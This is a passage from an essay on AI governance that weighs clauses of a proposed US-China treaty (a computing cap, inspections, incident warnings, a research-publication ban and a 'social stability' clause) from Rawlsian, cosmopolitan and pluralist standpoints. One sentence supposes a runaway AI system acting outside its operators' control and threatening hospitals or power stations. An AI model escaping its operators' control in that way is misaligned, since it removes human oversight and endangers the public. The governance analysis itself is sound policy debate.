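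4. No party may allow the publication of research that makes dangerous systems much easier to build.
5. Each party must stop AI systems from producing content that threatens social stability.

Rawlsians, cosmopolitans and pluralists would assess China's standing to co-author limits on AI development differently. A sympathetic Rawlsian thinks China is a decent people, while a sceptical Rawlsian thinks it is an outlaw state. A cosmopolitan asks how each clause of the agreement would affect individuals, and a pluralist asks whether the clause is a rule for coexistence between states.

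### The cap, the inspections and the warnings

The sympathetic Rawlsian would judge the cap from behind the veil of ignorance. A representative who did not know whether her people owned Colossus 2 or the site in Inner Mongolia would want the same cap for every country. She would reject a cap proportional to each country's existing computing power, because it would make the present ranking permanent.

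The sympathetic Rawlsian would also care how China came to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that Beijing will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. If that meant cutting off supplies China depends on, the sympathetic Rawlsian would object, because equals should not pressure each other into terms. The sceptical Rawlsian would not, because Rawls lets well-ordered peoples deny economic benefits to outlaw states. She would sign the cap as a truce and hope that it led to something better. The two could therefore approve the same text but disagree about how to obtain it and whether China had a right to help write it.

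The cosmopolitan would count both the people a larger model might kill and the patients who might go without a medicine it could have discovered. She would accept the cap if the danger was serious and the cap was no lower than necessary. She would have more reason to accept it if China complied, but not merely because China had signed.

For the pluralist, the cap is a good coexistence rule. A system that attacks computers or helps to make a pathogen can harm people in any country, and a one-party state can obey the cap and remain a one-party state. But the pluralist would object if the two states that wrote the cap forced it on others. Scher and colleagues propose imposing sanctions on governments that stay out and, if necessary, disrupting dangerous projects. A country facing an immediate threat might justify such measures as self-defence, but two powerful states could not justify them merely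 by citing a treaty that the target country had never accepted.

Inspection matters most to the sceptical Rawlsian, who would not sign the cap without it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact can work without trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The sympathetic Rawlsian does not object to inspection, since Rawls's peoples are allowed to check on each other. The pluralist accepts it if it is mutual, as it was under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

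The cosmopolitan has two worries about inspections. The first is privacy, because a data centre may hold millions of people's private messages. Inspectors need to know how many chips are running and whether they are training a model, but not what anybody typed. The second is the safety of an engineer who tells a foreign inspector about an undeclared building. Scher and colleagues rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and Miotti's draft includes a promise to protect whistleblowers, but in China the government could charge that engineer with leaking state secrets. Inspectors could reduce the risk by interviewing every employee in private, so that nobody stood out by agreeing to talk, and by relying as much as possible on satellite images and electricity records.

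The duty to give warning is the easiest of the five to accept. All four readers want a government to know quickly if a runaway system threatens its hospitals or power stations. They would want a narrow definition of an incident, based on what the system did outside its operators' control, so that no government could demand reports on a chatbot that had criticised it. The cosmopolitan would also want the people in danger to be warned. The pluralist would agree for dangers that cross borders and leave the rest to each country.

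### Research and "social stability"

The ban on publishing research has a real safety purpose, because better methods weaken a cap on computing. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 32 times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and they accept that the list of restricted topics may grow.

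Rawls's list of human rights does not include free expression, so the sympathetic Rawlsian cannot object to the clause as a human rights violation. He would still require Chinese officials to give scientists a serious answer when they protested, and he would expect liberal governments to respect their own citizens' freedom of speech. Democracies have tried such bans. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The magazine had been able to fight the order in court and in public, and the cosmopolitan would want a Chinese scientist to be able to do the same.

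That scientist would be in a much weaker position. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who wondered whether AI would lead to communism or to rule by a few technology companies. He cut short his description of communism because he worried that censors would block the post. People who already censor themselves this way will probably avoid anything a new ban might cover, and may not publish the warnings about dangerous systems that other countries most need.

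The sceptical Rawlsian would reject the clause as drafted, because it requires a government that imprisons critics to find and punish more forbidden writing. The cosmopolitan would too, unless independent courts could review each restriction. The pluralist is more open to it, since a dangerous method published in one country soon reaches the rest. But he would notice that the clause requires more of the United States than of China, because a one-party state could enforce it with powers it already has, whereas a democracy might have to weaken its protection of speech. A coexistence rule that would force democracies to govern differently is as bad as one that would require China to hold elections.

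All four would reject the clause on social stability. The sympathetic Rawlsian may tolerate such a rule inside a decent society that answers its dissenters, but he cannot expect liberal peoples to adopt it, because the reasons for it depend on an idea of political order that they reject. The sceptical Rawlsian and the cosmopolitan would see the clause as a promise to help silence people. An official could call a Uyghur's account of detention a threat to stability, and American companies would then have to train their models not to repeat it. The pluralist regards what a government's own citizens read as a domestic matter. He might instead accept a clause barring governments from using AI to impersonate another country's officials or voters.

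| | Sympathetic Rawlsian | Sceptical Rawlsian | Cosmopolitan | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing | Yes, with one ceiling for all | Yes, as a truce | Yes, if no stricter than the danger requires | Yes, for states that consent |
| Inspections | Yes | Yes, and essential | Yes, with protection for users and staff | Yes, if mutual |
| Warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes, and warn the public | Yes, for dangers abroad |
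| Ban on publishing | Only if narrow and open to protest | No | No, without independent courts | Only if narrow |
| Social stability | No | No | No | No |

Governments can enforce the first three clauses mainly by monitoring computing hardware. Large data centres are few and expensive, and they use a lot of electricity, so officials can find them without reading people's private messages. To enforce the last two clauses, officials would have to examine what people write. In China that would mean more repression, which is almost reason enough for a democracy not to sign.

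A very low ceiling blurs this distinction. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, which some university departments could afford. Running at half speed, those chips would take two weeks to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. To find such small groups of chips, a government would have to search laboratories and offices and question the people who work there. There may be good safety reasons for such a strict rule, but it gives a repressive government more excuses to intrude than a rule about giant data centres.

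### Would a cap entrench the regimes that sign it?

A critic may say that even the cap helps the Communist Party. It would make Chinese leaders look like guardians of humanity's future and give them a respectable reason to license every large computer in the country. They would keep the systems they already use for surveillance, because the cap would apply only to new training. A treaty that lasted for decades might also help them stay in power for that long.

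The prestige and the licensing are real drawbacks, though the party already has great power over Chinese companies. The argument about surveillance is weaker, because Amodei's own account of the danger undercuts it. He notes that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI could replace those people and read a whole country's communications to find dissent before it spread. If he is right, stronger AI would entrench the party far more than a treaty would, and a cap that both countries observed would delay that. Amodei wants democracies to build powerful AI first. But he concedes that even a balance of power between AI-armed states could leave each of them free to repress its own population, so an American lead would not by itself protect people in China.

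That defence of the cap fails if the cap exempts the state. A treaty that stopped companies from training large models but let armies and security services continue would leave the most dangerous systems with the people most likely to misuse them. The cap should therefore cover military and police projects, and inspectors should be able to visit them. The American and Chinese governments would both find this hard to accept.

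Other provisions could reduce the help that the treaty would still give the regime. The parties could state in the text that it authorises no monitoring of private communications, and they could leave out any praise for their political systems. Democracies could keep their restrictions on selling surveillance equipment. The treaty could also expire after perhaps five years unless the parties renewed it. They would then need to agree on what happened to the cap during a dispute, since a lapse could set off a race.

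Amodei has also called for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI by governments, and suggested that some large-scale surveillance should count as a crime against humanity. Democracies could pursue that in a separate agreement. If they made it a condition of the cap, they might lose the cap and leave Chinese dissidents facing stronger AI with no new protection.

### Have democracies authorised their own AI policies?

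The other objection is that democracies are in no position to complain about authorisation. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. President Trump, meanwhile, said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

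Companies make many of the most important decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how to slow everyone down. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in his January ranking, where he included AI companies among the possible threats and wrote that they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

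These facts weaken the American government's claim to speak for its people on AI, but that claim is still stronger than the Chinese government's. Polls do not decide policy in a democracy, and voters may dislike the pace of AI while caring more about something else. This poll also included no question about a treaty with China. Most importantly, Americans could publish the result, campaign on it and vote against a president who ignored it. Chinese citizens who thought their government was moving too fast would have no comparable way to organise or to remove it.

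The poll suggests that a limit might have more public support in the United States than the race it would replace. A president could test this by submitting the treaty to the Senate, which must approve formal treaties by a two-thirds majority. No legislature voted on the September understandings with China. A Senate debate would be slow, and the treaty might fail. But the president would have to explain the ceiling and the inspections in public, and a later president would find it harder to dismiss the treaty as a predecessor's private bargain.

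China's government cannot offer an equivalent vote, but it could publish the draft and invite comments, as it did with its 2023 rules on generative AI. This time it could also seek comments from independent scientists and ordinary users as well as companies, and publish their objections with a reply to each. That would fall well short of democratic authorisation, but it would give outsiders some evidence of whether the government was listening.

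The American and Chinese governments cannot speak for the rest of the world. Indians and Brazilians have no say in either government, yet a two-country council could decide which AI systems they may build and whether they may buy the chips. Countries that accept the treaty should be able to vote on changes to the ceiling, perhaps through seats that rotate among regions. Scher and colleagues fear that a larger council would react too slowly. To address that concern, the treaty could let the two founders tighten the ceiling in an emergency, with the change lapsing after ninety days unless the other members approved it.
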